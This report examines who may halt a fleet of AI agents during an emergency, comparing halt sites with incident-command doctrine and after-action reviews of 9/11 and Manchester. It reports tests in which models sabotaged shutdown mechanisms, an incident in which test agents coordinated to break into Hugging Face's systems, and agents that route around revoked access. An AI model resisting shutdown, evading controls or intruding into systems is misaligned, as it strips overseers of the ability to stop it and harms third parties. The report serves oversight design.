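# Who may halt a fleet of AI agents during an emergency

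## Where a fleet of AI agents can be stopped, and by whom

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it take actions through tools, accounts and services. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text or images for a person to use. Agentic AI connects a generative model to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A fleet is many agents that run together, usually on the same model and for the same organisation. The provider is the company that trains the model or serves it to others. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agents to work, for itself or its customers.

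When a fleet does harm, several firms each control part of the system, and someone has to act within minutes. Suppose a food wholesaler, the deployer, runs three hundred agents that watch stock levels and order from suppliers. One night a faulty price feed shows everything at a tenth of its price, and the agents begin to buy. The provider serves the same model to thousands of other customers, the agents' program runs on machines the wholesaler rents from a cloud company, and the orders arrive in the systems of forty suppliers. Each of these firms can halt something by pausing the agents, cutting them off or shutting them down, but it is much less clear that any of them can halt the whole fleet or has the right to.

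### The model and the program

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, gives the example of an email. A model asked to send one only outputs a request, and a program that holds the password to the mail account sends the email. The program is ordinary software, so in an emergency someone can stop it by revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model outputs.

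Instructing the model to accept a shutdown is a much weaker control. Perez cites tests on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over the user's. Those tests were staged dilemmas, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks the rate of resistance was about 16%. Even that is far too high for an emergency stop, so a dependable halt has to act on something the agents cannot alter.

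### Six halt sites

Perez counts at least six places where someone can interrupt a running system. The table lists each place and the party that usually controls it.

| Halt site | Usual controller | What a halt there stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider | New output | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The tool connections | Deployer | Use of that tool | The program, which may retry or take another route |
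| The program's server | Deployer or cloud host | The program on that machine | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Provider | The model's answers to requests | The program, with its tool calls already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computation on those chips | The program, if it runs on other machines |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment on that supply | Everything hosted elsewhere |

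In the wholesaler's case, the provider could refuse all further requests from that customer. The agents would get no new decisions from the model, but orders it had already requested would still go out from the program's queue. The wholesaler could cut the connection to its ordering system, and the program might then try another route, such as emailing a supplier's sales desk. Shutting down the rented server would end the program there, but a copy could still start on another machine, and much cloud software restarts failed programs automatically. If the provider instead took down the model's servers, thousands of uninvolved businesses would lose the model, while the wholesaler's program continued with any work it already had.

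Controlling the chips or cutting the power is a poor way to stop a fleet in an emergency of this size. Export rules govern who may acquire advanced chips, but not what the chips do afterwards. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would stop working unless someone renewed its licence. Versions of the technology exist, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, but the think tank believes they would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. Cutting the power needs no new technology, but it also cuts off every other customer on the same supply, and Perez warns that it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

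Contracts can move control from one firm to another. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. The models run in accounts that their makers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, so the model's maker is probably the wrong firm for a responder to call about those servers. By contrast, a deployer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines controls the model, the program and both sets of servers.

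The channel between agents is another halt site, one that exists only in a fleet. Perez adds it in a footnote, prompted by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test coordinated through a shared software store and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cutting such a channel leaves every agent running but isolated from the others. Agents can also delegate work to other agents, and a halt that misses the delegated work is incomplete, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or handed on.

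The suppliers control none of the sites in the table. Each of the forty can still refuse the wholesaler's orders when they arrive, but this protects only that supplier. Hugging Face similarly stopped the intrusion in its own systems before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### Narrow halts and broad ones

*AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, covers similar ground using "intervention levels", which range from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in November 2026. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. As the Bedrock case illustrates, an intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

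Every level also allows a choice of scale. At the network level, an intervention owner can block a single address or cut the connections between many addresses. At the infrastructure level, it can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Commercial products already offer this kind of choice. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that Axios reported can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The switch then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's description of its own product, and the product can block only credentials within its reach.

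Broad halts cause more collateral damage than narrow ones. If the wholesaler's agents also schedule chilled deliveries to hospitals, suspending the whole account to stop the buying also stops the deliveries. Narrow halts avoid this, but someone has to know where to apply them. Feldgoise and colleagues list what a person issuing an emergency order may need to find out: where the incident originates, which measure or combination of measures would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Finding the right person's phone number could easily take longer than the halt itself, especially at night.

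How hard a fleet is to stop depends on the incident. If a criminal rents a commercial model, responders can block the account and network address. If an agent has escaped its container without the deployer's knowledge, they may need several broad measures at once and have to coordinate more firms. Responders who know less about the incident are therefore likely to stop more bystanders along with the fleet.

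### Pause, isolate, roll back, shut down

A pause stops new actions and keeps the agents' state, so work can resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, defines a pause as a suspension at a particular step, with a token that lets the agent continue from that step once a stated condition holds. The wholesaler might pause all three hundred agents until someone has checked the price feed, losing a little time if the alarm proves false.

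Isolation cuts agents off from a tool, an account, a network or one another, but may leave them running. The wholesaler could revoke the agents' access to the ordering system and let them keep counting stock, so that its engineers could watch what they do. As described above, the risk is that an agent still running finds a way around the restriction.

Rolling back returns software or data to an earlier state, for example by restoring the stock database to its midnight copy. A shutdown ends the program. It is the most thorough way to stop a program but also the most disruptive, since it can lose unsaved state and interrupt a job halfway, for example after a payment is made but before the order is recorded. Tasks that the agents have scheduled in other systems remain after a shutdown, and Perez notes that a clean stop requires closing each of them in turn.

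None of the four can recall an order that has already reached a supplier. Tallam draws the line at the moment a tool call takes effect outside the system. The action can be blocked locally until then, but afterwards the only remedy is compensation, a further action that offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's task midway, similarly distinguishes the agent's own context, which its operators can always cut back, from the outside world, which they can only partly restore. For example, someone who sends a mistaken email can send a correction, and someone who buys an unwanted ticket can cancel it for a fee.

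*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The wholesaler's orders meet the first condition at best. The wholesaler can't change the suppliers' books without their help, and by morning some suppliers will have acted on the orders by loading lorries.

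Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents use and put 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least reversible class. Excluding the 333 tools rated as read-only, the share is more than half. These are draft ratings, prepared with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, again with AI help, 75 matched the draft and nearly all the others came out as harder to reverse, so if the count of 115 is wrong, it is probably too low.

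Rolling back an agent's actions can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved version of a file erased what a colleague had written since. Removing a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, and the database then looked as it had before the agent acted. The danger grows with a fleet because the changes of many agents interleave. Tallam treats undoing one agent's work among others' as an unsolved problem. Responders also cannot count on having a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found one of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

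Small harms can be just as permanent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant in Australia that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not put the person back.

### Who may halt, and who may restart

Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system has to settle four questions: what people can stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects; who may stop it, and against whose objection; what evidence justifies a halt; and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The red button stops the steps, anyone present may press it, and a trapped rider is evidence that a passer-by can understand. For a fleet of agents, several parties each hold part of every answer.

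Each of the wholesaler's orders may look reasonable on its own, and only the total shows that something is wrong. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whether responders should halt the agents when they are unsure. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, when a monitor raises an alarm, OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. Three hundred agents can still place many orders in that time.

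The information needed to decide whether to stop the agents is also split among different parties. A supplier may be the first to notice an absurd order, but only the wholesaler knows how much stock it needs. The provider may see a surge in requests but be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault or a busy night.

Halt authority is the recognised right to order or carry out a halt, and it often lies with someone other than the person who has the technical ability. An engineer at the cloud company can delete the wholesaler's server in seconds but has no standing to judge its purchases, while the wholesaler's night manager may have every right to stop the buying but lack the password to do it. Perez does not think that the same party must have both authority and ability, since a regulator can order a firm to use a control that the law obliges it to maintain. But the arrangement does need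 a dependable link between the two. Emergency services with separate legal powers create this link through unified command, under which they agree on a single plan. Perez found no law that obliges the firms behind a fleet to cooperate in a halt.

The link must also reject orders from impostors. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to, having merely changed a display name to match the owner's. A system outside the agent, which the agent cannot overrule or disable, should therefore check who is giving the order.

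Resume authority is the recognised right to decide that halted agents may run again. A halt may have to rest on suspicion, because waiting for proof lets the harm continue, but a restart can usually wait until someone has found and corrected the fault and dealt with the actions still pending. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends safe resumption procedures for halts that turn out to have been unwarranted, but someone must have the right to invoke them, and none of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined settles who. This gap matters most when several firms have each halted a part. If the cloud company restores the server on its own judgement while the wholesaler is still cancelling orders and the price feed is still wrong, the agents start buying again.

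## What emergency command doctrine says about who decides

Fire, police and ambulance services often have to act together when none of them can lawfully give the others orders. Their doctrine, written over about fifty years, sets out who takes charge first, how that person hands over command and which powers everyone else keeps. It describes how responders are meant to behave, and a service that adopts all of it can still fail in an emergency. But it covers in detail several of the questions that Perez asks about halting AI, and it is written for organisations that, like the firms behind the wholesaler's agents, have no common superior.

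### The failures behind the Incident Command System

Over thirteen days in 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies cooperated as well as they could but had great trouble communicating and coordinating. In 1971 Congress approved money for the US Forest Service to design a better system for southern California, where several fires could burn at once and need the same crews. Local, state and federal agencies joined the resulting programme, FIRESCOPE. Its best-known product is the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard structure for managing an incident.

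The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists eight faults that the system's designers set out to fix. Too many people reported to one supervisor, and lines of authority were unclear. Agencies organised their responses differently, used different terms and hardly planned together. Their radios were inadequate and incompatible, and information about the fires was missing or unreliable. The Forest Service thought the worst problem was probably that nobody had set clear objectives for the incident. Appointing a commander would have fixed only some of these faults, and the same probably holds for a fleet of agents. If the wholesaler, the cloud company and the provider mean different things by "pause", a person with full authority over all three could still give the wrong order.

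FIRESCOPE could not force its members to adopt the system, but in November 1978 the members of its board signed a commitment to implement it (FIRESCOPE, 1981). National adoption came later and relied partly on federal grants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president directed federal agencies to adopt a common system and to make its use a condition of their preparedness grants to states and cities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published that system, the National Incident Management System (NIMS), in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017, according to FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*. ICS is the part of NIMS that covers command at the scene.

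### How command begins, passes and ends

Under ICS, an incident has a commander almost from the start. The agency with primary responsibility decides in advance who may take command, and in practice this is usually the first qualified officer to arrive. That officer announces over the radio that they are in command and where they will command from, and holds every management job until they assign it to someone else. A fairly junior officer may therefore run the first ten minutes of a disaster.

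A more senior officer who arrives later does not take over automatically. In the procedure taught in FEMA's training courses, the incoming commander assesses the situation with the outgoing one, then receives a briefing on the objectives, the resources present and what they have done so far. The two agree on a time for the change and announce it to everyone on the incident. Until then, the first officer remains in command. This is meant to prevent a period when both officers believe they are in charge, or each believes the other is.

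An incident can also outgrow the agency that first responded. The official legally responsible for the area, such as a county executive, may bring in an outside management team and give its commander a written delegation of authority. This letter typically sets legal and financial limits, states the official's priorities and specifies what the commander must report. The official keeps ultimate responsibility. A commander acting within their own agency's ordinary powers needs no letter.

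Responders end command just as deliberately, releasing crews under a plan and returning responsibility to the ordinary authorities. In April 2025, for instance, agencies responding to a sheen of unknown origin on the East River in Brunswick, Georgia, signed a memo that passed oversight of the remaining work to the state's Environmental Protection Division (U.S. Coast Guard, *Unified Command begins transition of jurisdiction of Brunswick East River Mystery Sheen*, 2025).

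A similar handover rule would have helped when the cloud company restored the wholesaler's server too early. Its engineer would have had to find out who held command and ask first. But ICS doesn't settle who may resume operations in general. When command ends, the right to restart a factory or reopen a pipeline remains with whoever held it before, which may be the company whose equipment caused the emergency.

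### Several commanders, one plan

Unity of command means that each responder reports to only one supervisor. Unified command is a separate arrangement that agencies use when none of them has the authority or resources to manage an incident alone. Each agency with legal responsibility supplies a commander, and the commanders jointly approve a single set of objectives.

Under the 2017 edition of NIMS, unified command leaves each agency's authority, responsibility and accountability unchanged. A police commander, for example, still cannot send a fire crew into a building. The agencies share a plan and a single operations section chief, often from the agency most involved, who directs all the crews. A firefighter can take direction from another county's officer because the firefighter's own commander has approved the plan.

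The incident action plan is the shared document that records the objectives, tactics and assignments for a set period, often twelve or twenty-four hours. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics* recommends a plan for every incident but does not always require a written one. Writing it down matters more when the incident will outlast one period, grows more complex or involves several agencies. A runaway fleet of agents involves several organisations from the first minute, but it may do most of its damage before anyone could draft a plan, so the firms would have to agree on most of it beforehand.

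For oil and chemical spills, US doctrine also gives the company responsible a seat in the command. The U.S. Coast Guard's 1998 instruction *COMDTINST 3120.14* describes a unified command made up of a federal coordinator, a state commander who also represents local agencies, and the "Responsible Party". The company may know the ship or pipeline best and control the equipment needed to stop the leak, but it also has reasons to play down the damage and limit its costs. A deployer whose agents are making uncontrolled purchases is in much the same position. It has the knowledge and some of the controls, but it loses money for every hour the agents are idle.

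ICS works best at an incident with a single location. FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006) acknowledged the difficulty of applying it to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear terrorism, where an event may have no single site, spread over a wide area or develop slowly. Such events would need "extraordinary coordination" between governments, private firms and other organisations. The document suggested an area command, which oversees several incident commands, sets priorities among them and allocates scarce resources. The wholesaler's forty suppliers might each be handling a small incident, and someone would need to recognise these as parts of one emergency. But an area command gets its authority from the agencies that set it up, and no one has equivalent authority over forty suppliers and a cloud company.

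Both kinds of command differ from coordination. An emergency operations centre, usually some distance from the scene, collects information, finds people and equipment, and supports the commanders. Senior officials may also meet as a multiagency coordination group to decide which incident gets a scarce resource first. Neither the centre nor the group normally directs the crews. In a fleet emergency, the provider might be better suited to this supporting role than to command. It can see whether the same fault is appearing at other customers and warn them, but it cannot judge their purchases.

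### When the commanders disagree

Unified command depends on agreement, and the general NIMS text gives no commander a tie-breaking vote. The National Response Team, a group of US federal agencies, gives more specific guidance for spills. It advises that members who cannot agree should normally defer to the agency with primary jurisdiction over the disputed issue. This works if the members can agree on which agency has primary jurisdiction.

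The Coast Guard's instruction gives the federal coordinator "ultimate authority" over the incident, even though the state and the company share command. *Politics of a Shipboard Incident*, an article in the firefighters' trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, describes the same power at fires aboard ships. If the unified commanders cannot agree, the Coast Guard can compel the parties or use its own authority to ensure that someone takes appropriate action. But the Coast Guard does not fight fires aboard vessels, so the party that settles the dispute lacks the ability to do the work. Perez accepts the same split for halts.

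The coordinator's power over a spill comes from the Clean Water Act, which lets the federal government direct both private and public efforts to remove the pollution. ICS gives the parties a common plan and a forum for disagreements, but it cannot by itself make an unwilling company obey. Firms could copy the whole structure for AI agents and still be unable to make one of them disconnect a paying customer.

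Agencies may also adopt unified command in name only. Eric Holdeman, a writer on emergency management, complains in *Waterside Disaster Response in Hawaii Ends* that many agencies claim to practise it but mostly sit in their own command posts and do little joint work. Reviews of the responses to 11 September and the Manchester Arena bombing found similar separation. Holdeman considers the Coast Guard the best agency at setting up a real unified command, though this is one practitioner's opinion. The Coast Guard has had a lot of practice, but its legal power to overrule other agencies may also give them a reason to take part.

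### The safety officer's power to stop

The commander of a large incident appoints a safety officer to watch for dangers to the responders and advise on them. Most of this work goes through the commander, but the 2017 edition of NIMS gives the safety officer immediate authority to stop or prevent unsafe acts. A federal workplace rule on hazardous-substance emergencies gives the officer a similar legal power. If the safety officer judges that an activity involves imminent danger, the officer may "alter, suspend, or terminate" it, and must immediately tell the person in charge how to correct the hazard.

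Suppose a crew is about to enter a burning warehouse and the safety officer sees the roof sag. The officer orders the crew to stay out and then informs the commander. The officer can stop the entry but has no authority to choose what the crew does instead. That decision belongs to the commander, who still runs the incident and may choose to fight the fire from outside, brace the roof or let the building burn.

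ICS can separate the two rights because an unnecessary halt does much less harm than a delayed one. Stopping when the roof is sound loses the crew a few minutes, but asking permission over a busy radio channel when it is unsound could kill them. The commander is also concentrating on the fire and may have ordered the entry, so someone else is more likely to notice the danger.

The safety officer's role is probably the most useful precedent in ICS for a fleet of agents. The wholesaler could authorize one person to stop purchases at once without asking the head of purchasing, but not to place or cancel orders. Like the safety officer, that person would have to report the halt immediately, and the head of purchasing would decide what to do next.

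The precedent has limits, however. The safety officer's job is mainly to protect responders, while most of the people a fleet harms are outsiders. The officer also works for the commander on the same incident, so the precedent doesn't support a supplier or cloud company that wants to halt another firm's agents. The power is best suited to narrow halts, since a sweeping one could also stop the hospital deliveries. The precedent also assumes that orders will be obeyed. Firefighters generally step back when the safety officer tells them to, but the shutdown tests suggest that agents may not.

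The workplace rule also does not specify who decides that a hazard has been corrected well enough for work to resume. It requires the safety officer to tell the commander how to correct the hazard, which implies that work may resume afterwards.

### How many subordinates one supervisor can direct

The 1970 fires exposed overloaded supervisors, among other faults, so ICS has a rule on span of control, the number of people or units that one supervisor directs. Its wording has loosened over time. *Command and Management Under NIMS*, an earlier training text, gives an effective span of three to seven and recommends five. Outside that range, the organisation may need to expand or consolidate. Exceptions are usually for lower-risk work or for crews working close together. The 2008 edition of NIMS kept the range and called five optimal, but added that eight to ten might be optimal in a large police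 operation.

The 2017 wording keeps five subordinates per supervisor as the optimum but treats it as a guideline. FEMA's *NIMS Management* states that effective management "frequently necessitates ratios significantly different from this" and that supervisors should use their judgement. A diagram caption on the same page still gives the old range of three to seven. When a span becomes unmanageable, FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* advises the supervisor to appoint subordinate supervisors or redistribute people among the existing ones.

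Applying this ratio literally to the wholesaler would be absurd. At one supervisor for every five agents, its 300 agents would need 60 supervisors, who would need 12 above them, then 3, then 1, for a total of 76 people. Even at one to seven, the total would be 51. The figure of five was meant for human crews, and agents don't need the same kind of attention. The earlier training text does count "reporting elements" rather than individuals, so a whole crew can count as one. By analogy, the wholesaler could divide its agents into a few groups, each with its own controls, and make one person responsible for halting several groups. This would help that person act, but it would not help them notice that a whole group had gone wrong.

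### The British tiers, where no service commands another

British doctrine is firmer about keeping the services separate. The UK Cabinet Office's *Emergency Response and Recovery* (2013) defines command as authority that goes with a role or rank within one organisation. No responding agency has command over another's people or equipment, even if the others recognise it as the lead. The College of Policing's *Multi-agency emergency response planning* (2026) still directs officers to the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, or JESIP, the shared doctrine for the emergency services. Under JESIP, responders should meet at one location, speak without jargon and agree on a lead organisation. JESIP's *Introduction to the Joint Doctrine* describes a commander as someone with delegated authority to make decisions for their own organisation.

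Emergency command doctrine divides the work into three tiers. At the operational tier, people carry out tasks at the scene. At the tactical tier, the senior officers on the ground set priorities, allocate resources and coordinate the tasks. At the strategic tier, commanders consider the wider consequences and set the overall aim. Many services call their own commanders at these tiers bronze, silver and gold, labels that refer to functions rather than ranks. The agencies may also form a joint group at each tier. The strategic one is the Strategic Co-ordinating Group, which a police officer usually chairs.

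That chair coordinates but does not command, even when the same person is also the police's gold commander. The group cannot issue orders to its members. It decides by discussion and consensus, and it must log its decisions, including any it deferred or chose not to take. One paragraph of the guidance describes calling in the strategic level "to take overall command", but the more detailed passages on the group rule that out.

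One organisation can give another control of its people or equipment for a set time and purpose while keeping command of them and remaining responsible for them. *Emergency Response and Recovery* uses "control" to mean authority combined with the means to manage resources. This arrangement could suit a fleet emergency well. The cloud company could let the wholesaler's incident lead control the affected server for two hours, only to stop the purchases, without handing over the server or accepting a general duty to obey customers. The two firms would need to settle the terms in advance, because they would be hard to negotiate well during an emergency.

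Reaching consensus takes time, and British doctrine reduces the delay in two ways. Each organisation must send someone senior enough to commit its resources on the spot, which would exclude a duty engineer who has to call the legal department first. Under the doctrine, it is also better to convene the strategic group as a precaution and then stand it down than to convene it late, under pressure. A precautionary group can start by sharing information remotely. Even so, the group has no procedure for overruling a member who refuses, and the guidance relies on trust built through training and exercises.

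The strategic group can call on a Science and Technical Advice Cell, which pools the available evidence, tries to reach a common view and records its advice. The cell may include technical advisers from the site's operator, so the firm can inform the decision without making it. After the emergency phase, a separate group coordinates recovery, and its chair usually passes to another agency, such as the local council, if that agency is better placed. Likewise, the organisation best suited to halt a fleet of AI agents may be the wrong one to decide when to restart it.

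### Incident command in software firms

Software companies have borrowed heavily from ICS to deal with outages. O'Reilly's *The Incident Management System (IMS)*, a chapter in a book for IT staff, opens with the 1970 fires. Thousands of skilled firefighters lacked a common framework that could grow and shrink with the incident. An engineering team can have the same trouble when a website fails and twenty people start changing settings at once.

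*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes the company's version. An incident commander assigns roles and keeps any they have not delegated. An operations team works on the fault and is the only group allowed to change the system during the incident. Others handle communication and planning. A shared document, which several people can edit at once, serves much the same purpose as an incident action plan. The outgoing commander hands over by telling the successor explicitly that they are now in command, and stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges it.

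PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers to faults, publishes its own guide to incident response. Under this guide, the incident commander outranks everyone else on the call, including the chief executive. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander should ask whether they want to take over command. Before a risky step, the commander should ask whether anyone strongly objects, which is quicker than asking whether everyone agrees.

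These methods depend on a common employer. Google can allow only its operations team to make changes because everyone involved works for Google or answers to it, and PagerDuty's chief executive can tell the staff in advance to obey the incident commander. Software firms have thus mainly adapted the form of ICS used when one organisation is in charge. Their published guides cover the harder case, in which organisations keep separate powers, in much less detail. If the wholesaler's incident commander decides to stop the agents, the wholesaler's own engineers have to comply, but the cloud company receives only a customer's request.

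## After-action reviews of emergencies with divided authority

An after-action review is an official or commissioned account of how a response went and what should change. Reviewers reconstruct commanders' decisions from recordings, logs and interviews, often over many months. These reviews are probably the best record of how well emergency doctrine works when several organisations each control part of a response. They are especially useful on evacuation orders, which resemble halts because someone has to interrupt work before the danger is certain, and someone must later decide that it is safe to resume.

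### Orders that did not arrive in New York

In July 2001 Mayor Rudolph Giuliani updated a directive that named one agency as incident commander for each type of emergency in New York. The mayor's Office of Emergency Management was to coordinate at the scene. When the attacks of 11 September came two months later, the fire and police departments each still considered themselves operationally autonomous, according to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The Port Authority, which had built the World Trade Center, had its own police there, and a private developer had taken control of the buildings six weeks before the attacks.

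The first plane hit the North Tower at 8:46. By about 8:50 a fire chief had set up a command post in its lobby, according to a review that the fire department (FDNY) requested from the consultancy McKinsey. By 8:57 the chiefs had told building staff and a Port Authority officer to evacuate the undamaged South Tower as well. At 9:00 the Port Authority's police commander at the site ordered all civilians out of the complex.

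The deputy fire safety director in the South Tower, who made the announcements there, told a colleague at 8:49 that he would wait to hear from the fire department before ordering an evacuation. At about that time, an announcement told occupants that their building was safe and that they should stay in or return to their offices, and many did. The Port Authority's order went out on a radio channel that the deputy director could not hear, and investigators never learned whether the fire chiefs' order reached him. At about 9:02, less than a minute before the second plane hit, a new announcement told people they could begin to leave if conditions warranted.

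Two commanders had therefore ordered the evacuation while the man at the microphone was waiting for an order. The same thing could easily happen in a fleet emergency. The wholesaler's night manager might email the cloud company's support address to ask for a halt while the engineer on duty waits for a phone call from someone in charge.

The city's 911 operators and fire dispatchers also did not hear of the fire chiefs' decision. For the next hour they often told callers in both towers to stay where they were, the standard advice for a fire in a tall building. A group of Port Authority employees on the 64th floor of the North Tower could have walked down, but officers at a police desk in Jersey City told them to wait near the stairs for the police. Officers at another desk, at Newark Airport, told someone phoning on the group's behalf that they should leave. The group started down late, and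 most of them died when the tower collapsed.

Fire department radios worked badly inside the towers after a bombing in 1993, so the Port Authority paid for a repeater to strengthen their signals. On 11 September, someone pressed only one of the two buttons needed to make it fully work from the lobby desk. The chiefs tested it, could not transmit and gave up on it, although firefighters in the South Tower later used the same channel on their portable radios. Anyone who relies on an emergency control for AI agents would also need to practise using it, including staff on the night shift.

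### An order without a reason

The South Tower fell at 9:59. A fire department boat immediately reported the collapse on a dispatch channel, but the chiefs had abandoned every command post at the site and nobody there received the message. Within a minute, a chief leaving the North Tower lobby ordered all units out of that building without knowing that the other tower had fallen. The officer running the police department's specialist rescue teams had seen the collapse, and he told his teams about it when he ordered them to leave. One team found the news so hard to believe that they asked him to repeat it.

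The 9/11 Commission found that at most 32 of the fire companies dispatched to the North Tower were inside it, and that at least 24 of these received the instruction to evacuate, by radio or from other responders. Many of these firefighters still died because they stopped to help people, tried to regroup or did not hurry. Several survivors believed that they and others would have moved faster had they known that the South Tower had collapsed. Police teams on their way down also passed on the warning, but one firefighter said he would not take an evacuation instruction from a police officer that morning. The North Tower fell at 10:28. The attack on New York killed 343 members of the fire department, 37 Port Authority police officers and 23 city police officers.

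The failure here came after the order arrived. The people who received it had reasons to keep working, and most had no explanation for the order. An engineer asked to shut down a paying customer's server is in a similar, though far less dangerous, position. The engineer will probably act sooner if the message gives the reason and comes from someone whose role they recognise.

The 9/11 Commission thought there were too many variables to calculate whether poor coordination between the police and fire departments had been catastrophic. Police helicopter crews saw the towers from outside, and their later warnings about the North Tower would have helped the fire chiefs, who could not hear them. But no helicopter crew predicted either collapse before the South Tower fell.

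The 9/11 Commission recommended a unified command that could deploy every responder, and a field intelligence unit to combine information from all of them, including 911 operators. New York's May 2004 plan allowed two or more agencies to lead jointly but did not require one overall command post, and the commissioners judged this inadequate. They also urged agencies nationwide to adopt the Incident Command System. A group set up to follow the Commission's work later found that many communities still had no unified plan for responding across jurisdictions, according to The Daily Signal.

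### The Pentagon's practised command

Authority at the Pentagon was, if anything, more divided. Arlington County's fire department was responsible for the fire, the Secretary of Defense controlled the building, and the FBI was in charge of any terrorist crime scene. The plane hit at about 9:38. Within four minutes the fire department had established command, according to the after-action report for Arlington County, and nobody ever challenged its authority.

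Assistant Chief James Schwartz took over as incident commander soon afterwards. When the county's fire chief arrived, he left Schwartz in command and dealt with the press and other outside demands. Special Agent Chris Combs joined Schwartz as the FBI's representative. Combs was a former New York firefighter who taught at the area's fire academies and already knew Schwartz well. At 9:55 Schwartz ordered everyone away from the damaged section because it was about to collapse. Part of it fell two minutes later and injured no responders.

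At six that evening Schwartz gathered representatives of all the organisations involved and explained how his single command would become a unified one, in which the fire department would still make the final decisions. The FBI took command of the site for the investigation on 21 September, once the fire and rescue work was over, and the Defense Department took back control on 28 September, as the site returned to ordinary use.

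The reviewers credited much of this to practice. Local agencies had worked together on presidential inaugurations and international conferences, and the area's governments had adopted a common version of ICS in March 2001. The District of Columbia's fire department was the main exception. Arlington's dispatch centre asked it to hold a few units at a staging area, but the department sent a contingent about three times as large straight to the Pentagon and kept its own command throughout. The reviewers recommended replacing units that refuse to join a unified structure. The advice is reasonable for fire engines, which a neighbouring county can supply, but the wholesaler cannot replace its cloud company in the middle of the night.

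The responses in New York and Arlington differed in more than joint command, which Arlington had and New York lacked. The 9/11 Commission thought that ICS, along with trust and regional cooperation, explained much of the success at the Pentagon, but it called the two experiences "not comparable". Arlington had a single site near ground level, which responders could secure fairly easily, while New York had two towers burning about a thousand feet up.

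### The cost of stopping for a false alarm

Schwartz ordered three full evacuations of the Pentagon site in the first 24 hours, in addition to the one before the collapse. The first came at about 10:15, when Combs passed on a warning that another hijacked airliner was twenty minutes away. Combs confirmed this with the control tower at the nearby airport and kept Schwartz informed until the plane crashed in Pennsylvania. The other two followed reports of unidentified aircraft, one that afternoon and one the next morning. Those planes were carrying the attorney general and the director of FEMA.

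Each time, firefighters shut off their hoses and moved several hundred yards in full gear, then watched the fire spread back into parts of the building. Medical crews sent some patients to hospital before fully assessing them.

The FBI had by then moved its senior people, including Combs, to a separate post, so nobody with Schwartz could quickly find out who was on the planes. The reviewers thought Schwartz had to evacuate, given what he knew. They recommended keeping a senior FBI representative at the command post at all times and giving the commander timely, reliable reports of threats. They did not suggest making it harder to order an evacuation.

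This complicates the case for the safety officer's power to stop work, which assumes that unnecessary halts do little harm. A halt does more harm when the emergency continues during the pause, or when it also stops useful work, such as the wholesaler's hospital deliveries. A provider's engineer on the call who can say within minutes whether other customers have the same fault could prevent some of these halts and shorten others.

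### Manchester's unused joint procedure

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena. Britain's emergency services already had a shared doctrine, JESIP, but made little use of it in their response. The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a statutory public inquiry chaired by Sir John Saunders, examined why.

Inspector Dale Sexton, the police force's duty officer, was initially in command. PA Media's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) reports Saunders's finding that Sexton soon had more tasks than he could manage, which affected "who received information", the resources available and what other commanders decided. Sexton failed to declare a major incident, and other police commanders compounded the mistake. According to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures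 of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*, the services did not share a meeting point, and their control rooms were not using a joint radio channel. IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response* reports that only one paramedic entered the scene in the first forty minutes and that firefighters did not arrive until two hours after the explosion.

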